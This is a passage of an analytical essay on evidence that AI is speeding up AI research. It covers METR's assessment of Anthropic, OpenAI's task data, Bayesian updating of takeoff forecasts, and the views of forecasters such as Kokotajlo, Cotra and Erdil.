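METR saw the redacted evidence and used it, so the redactions did not themselves bias its conclusions, but they prevent anyone else from checking the reasoning. Anthropic could also refuse requests for data, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. Full publication might not end the argument, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain how to combine it.

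Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since a list of which methods work would be valuable to a competitor. It is less convincing for totals, such as the yearly improvement in software efficiency, because they would help outsiders measure the acceleration much more than they would help competitors copy it.

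Others may suspect the timing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. But the finding also strengthens the case for regulation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up was awkward. Anthropic therefore had incentives both for and against a finding of acceleration, and METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

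METR disclosed two possible conflicts of its own. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also said it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This risk could make METR too gentle about the secrecy, but it gives METR no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration.

### OpenAI and Google

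OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but most of it concerns activity rather than the pace of progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

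Spending on AI is an unreliable measure of research progress for the same reason. From OpenAI's graph, dprkay estimated that by mid-August a researcher who used AI more heavily than 90% of colleagues was using about $7,500 worth a day at list prices, double the figure five weeks earlier. OpenAI's actual cost may be far lower. Such growth shows how much researchers want the help, but a company can double its use of AI without doubling what it discovers.

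In November, a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined where agents were still unreliable. Naam used its data to compare forecasts with real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far less between June and October than forecast.

This is the best published evidence against an acceleration at OpenAI, but it measures something different from the AECI. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data on real tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic is ahead or whether performance on real tasks improves more slowly than benchmark scores at every company. Naam compares growth only for OpenAI. For Google, he gives a gap at a single point in time, which can't show whether progress there has sped up.

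### Where an acceleration is visible

| Who and when | Measure | Change of pace | Whether AI's help caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, from 2024 | ECI, time horizons, mathematics | Roughly twice as fast | Very unlikely, because AI helped too little |
| Industry, from 2024 | WeirdML | None detected | No change to explain |
| Anthropic, since October 2025 | AECI | 1.9 times as fast, or 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods | Probably in large part by October 2026, but on secret evidence |
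| Same period, all developers included | METR's wider comparison | 1.4 times as fast | Unclear |
| Public models, 2026 | METR's time horizon | Still growing exponentially, with the longest horizons too uncertain to show a change | Can't be determined |
| OpenAI, June to October 2026 | Length of real research tasks | Slower than forecasts | Too short a period to judge |

Premise 5 is probably false for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, because even METR's lower figures are mostly above 1.1. For the rest of the industry, it is true only in the narrower sense that no clear speedup has followed the one in 2024.

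None of these measures shows a pace that is still increasing. Anthropic's AECI scores fit two straight lines, as they would if the pace had changed once. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, which would be a continuing acceleration. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to distinguish that from a single change yet.

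## How far the evidence should move a forecast

Forecasters can't wait for the error bars to shrink, so they have to decide how much uncertain evidence should change their minds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a fast takeoff is near, divided by its probability if no fast takeoff is near. It turns the odds someone gave before the observation into the odds they should give after it:

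odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to a probability of 80%.

### What a flat trend and an acceleration are worth

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a takeoff is near. If AI gives researchers little help, the trend will probably look flat either way, with a probability of, say, 0.90 if a takeoff is near and 0.97 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.93, so a flat trend lowers the person's belief only to about 48%. If AI already does much of the research, a coming takeoff should already be affecting the trend, and the probabilities of a flat trend might be 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio is then 0.25, and belief falls to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how people who disagree about how much AI was helping can draw different conclusions from the same flat trend.

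If a flat trend has a probability of 0.2 when the takeoff hypothesis is true and 0.8 when it is false, then a visible acceleration has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and seeing one raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 80%. With these probabilities, anyone who starts at 50% and would lower their belief by 30 points after a flat trend must also raise it by 30 points after an acceleration.

It can be consistent to explain away a flat trend and still treat an acceleration as strong evidence. In the case where AI helps little, an acceleration has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.03. It is unlikely either way, so its absence means little, but seeing one raises belief to 77%. This holds only if other causes rarely produce an acceleration, and in 2024 the pace of AI progress roughly doubled with almost no help from AI.

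The table adds a 20% chance that something else, such as a new training method, produces a visible acceleration whether or not a takeoff is near.

| Situation, starting from 50% | Belief after a flat trend | Belief after an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps little, no other cause | 48% | 77% |
| AI helps little, 20% chance of another cause | 48% | 56% |
| AI does much of the work, no other cause | 20% | 80% |
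| AI does much of the work, 20% chance of another cause | 20% | 70% |

An acceleration can lose most of its value as evidence if something other than AI could have caused it, but the value of a flat trend stays the same. People who discounted the flat trend because AI was helping too little therefore need good evidence that AI caused the later speedup before they count it as support for a takeoff.

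Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls the way people have revised their forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric". One test is whether the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out before the evidence arrives. In the top row, an acceleration would add 27 percentage points but has only a 6.5% chance of happening, so the much more likely flat trend has to subtract about two. Each time the trend stays flat, the forecast should therefore fall slightly.

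Updates from successive flat quarters don't simply add up. Eight flat quarters, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.93, would lower belief in a takeoff from 50% to 36% if they were independent. But if the trend was flat because AI was too weak to help, that one fact explains all eight quarters, and the later ones add little evidence.

Forecasters can avoid much of the argument over new evidence by stating in advance how it would change their forecasts. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers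 on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would become 20.5% and 18%. Treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1 for the experts. Neither group thought that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be very informative, because many already expected AI to reach them by 2027.

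The survey's sample was tiny, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It is still a useful standard for the later evidence from Anthropic, because a doubled pace at one company is well below the threefold acceleration in the survey's question.

### Why a doubled pace may not lead to an explosion

A company can double its pace once and then not speed up any further. OpenAI seems to have done this after 2024, and coding agents could have a similar effect if they remove one delay in research but leave the others.

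Feedback from AI to research can also sustain a faster pace without running away. If software supplies half of progress, a loop gain of two-thirds would make software improve 1/(1 − ⅔) = 3 times as fast, which would keep the overall pace doubled indefinitely. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the corresponding loop gain is about 0.58. Both figures assume that growth has settled at its new rate, so the true gain could be higher or lower, but an observed doubling doesn't require a loop gain above 1.

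Compute may limit the process even if the loop is stronger for now. Critics infer from US manufacturing that software progress can reach at most six times its old pace. Under that ceiling, overall progress could rise from two to about three and a half times its old pace, but no further until companies had more chips.

Compute may also explain part of the speedup so far. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that twice the usual amount of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. Such an increase is likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. It would still leave most of a doubling in the pace of progress unexplained, but the rest would be easier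 to explain without a huge labour speedup.

Tadepalli also asks what a company would give up to keep its AI, as a test of the large labour speedups that Anthropic's staff report. At a speedup of seven, a company should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than lose its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of team compute, which implies a speedup of about 1.3. However, that question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 itself made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1.7, still far below seven.

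### The AI Futures Project's changes of direction

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their dates both later and sooner. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* presented a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier one. Much of the delay came from expecting less speedup before full automation. Improvements to the model affected the forecast more than new data did, so the delay was only partly a response to a flat trend. FutureSearch, which co-wrote the original timeline forecast, notes that Kokotajlo also cited slightly slower progress than expected.

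Lifland forecast a later start but still thought takeoff could be fast, giving a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

The new model predicted only a small speedup from partial automation, which made a flat trend less informative and a large speedup more surprising. Seeing a large speedup would therefore require a bigger revision of the forecast. In a reply to a reader, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters looked forward to comparing the model with real data on early speedups.

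| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, as of January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less speedup expected before full automation |
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Automated Coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speedup and revenue |
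| Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row is for a more advanced milestone than the others, which makes Lifland's change especially large.

The spring revision did not depend on AI speeding up research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months and Lifland every four and a half, both down from five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. A person could accept all of this as evidence that powerful AI was closer without seeing any sign that AI progress was feeding back into AI research.

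The November revision relied much more on feedback. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They kept only the simulated futures that had reached this speedup by November 2026, and in those the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

Among simulations that reached a speedup of 1.7 in November, keeping only those that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later. Most of the simulations that reached 1.7 had a smaller speedup in May, so they were climbing faster. So although a flat trend makes a takeoff look less likely while it lasts, it can make one look closer once a large speedup follows.

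This method is only as reliable as the 1.7 estimate. The group's own models had given such a result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would have a 70% chance of reporting about 1.7 if the speedup were real, and a 10% chance if it were not. Someone who initially gave the speedup a 4% chance should then raise that to only 23%. If the chance of a false report were 2% instead, they should raise it to 59%. The redacted evidence matters so much because it could help establish which error rate is closer to the truth.

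Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods. One extends the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose and interpret experiments, and gives a date of July or September 2027 with no further acceleration. Another extrapolates staff-reported labour speedups and gives mid-2028. Both rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They do show that progress no longer has to accelerate further for AI to take over AI research soon, since the recent pace could be enough. They don't show whether progress would then become explosive.

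The group also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about the step from automating AI research to matching experts in every other field. That step may need data from those fields, which better AI researchers can't necessarily produce.

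### Greenblatt's forecast and Cotra's extrapolation

Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate of the speedup is about twofold, but that includes other causes, so the fairer comparison is with the 1.7 times that METR guesses is due to AI. If that guess is right, AI added between two and five times as much speed as Greenblatt expected.

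Greenblatt based his forecast on how much he thought AI was helping researchers. In August, he privately estimated a labour speedup of 1.7, which would make overall progress about 1.15 to 1.25 times as fast under common assumptions. If METR is right, he probably underestimated the labour speedup or how much it affects progress. But if Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, and his forecast was correct.

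Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and the companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Mowshowitz thought people who made large revisions to their forecasts in November should have made them earlier. This criticism is fair if the companies' statements were reliable. But Anthropic's estimates had been hard to check, so confirmation by an outside evaluator can reasonably count as further evidence.

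Cotra wrote that if acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Her key assumption is that better AI will keep speeding up researchers by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the pace of progress keeps doubling, and on how much progress each doubling takes. As a simplified example, suppose the pace has already doubled and doubles again with each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks, so any amount of progress would take less than 12 months. If each doubling takes two years' worth of progress instead, any amount would take less than two years. That is closer to Anthropic's recent record, because its pace doubled once while it made about two years' worth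 of progress. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, four more years' worth of progress would take two years.

Anthropic's benchmark scores don't yet show compounding, so sceptics have a new version of the missing-acceleration argument. They can accept that AI has doubled the pace of progress and ask why the pace isn't still rising. A few months of data isn't enough to answer that, but if Cotra's assumption is right, the rise should be obvious by late 2027.

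### Erdil's doubts about a software explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes rapid progress seriously but doubts that feedback will carry it very far. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

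Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in an explosion driven by AI finding better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The improvement would have to continue over many orders of magnitude and might pack ten years of progress into six months. A doubled pace of progress doesn't refute his view, because it shows that AI can help research with today's chips but doesn't show how far the gains would go before new ideas ran short.

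The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is smaller than it sounds. One more observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to even odds. METR had published its assessment three weeks before their conversation, so he had presumably already taken it into account. If he treated it as evidence of that strength, he must have started at about 6%. He may instead have started higher and given it less weight, for instance because the most important parts are secret. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

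### Institutions and the pace of change

Some sceptics think faster AI research would not by itself transform society quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

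METR's finding is compatible with this position because it concerns well-specified tasks. The argument is less convincing for research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own new model as soon as the model is ready, while hospitals and courts may take years to change how they work. Slow institutions would therefore delay the wider effects of a takeoff more than the takeoff itself. They could also delay the research if it came to need new factories, outside data or government permission.

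METR's 2025 survey found a similar division. The experts' median probabilities for extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so people who agree about acceleration can still expect very different consequences. METR reports that the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

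### What each side should see next

The right-hand column below gives the evidence that would weaken each position, judging by the arguments for it.

| View | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI that can replace human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | People still lead most AI research in 2028, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra's extrapolation | A pace that keeps rising with each generation of models | Progress continues at its new pace without speeding up again |
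| Erdil | Rapid progress that software alone can't turn into an explosion | The pace keeps climbing even when a company has few extra chips |
| Naam | Real research tasks continue to lag far behind benchmarks | Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google start to catch up |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Quick gains on checkable tasks, slower gains on open-ended work and gradual social effects | AI does open-ended work equally well, and organisations soon let it run teams and spend large sums |

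Some middle positions will be harder to test. Mowshowitz worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. If it didn't arrive in 2027, that would hardly count against the forecast. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if it still hadn't arrived by the end of 2028, unless someone had deliberately slowed development.

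For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at either would do little to settle his dispute with Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year. A better test would be whether research keeps speeding up at a company whose chip supply has stopped growing quickly, but outsiders could check this only if the company published both its progress and the amount of compute it uses for experiments.
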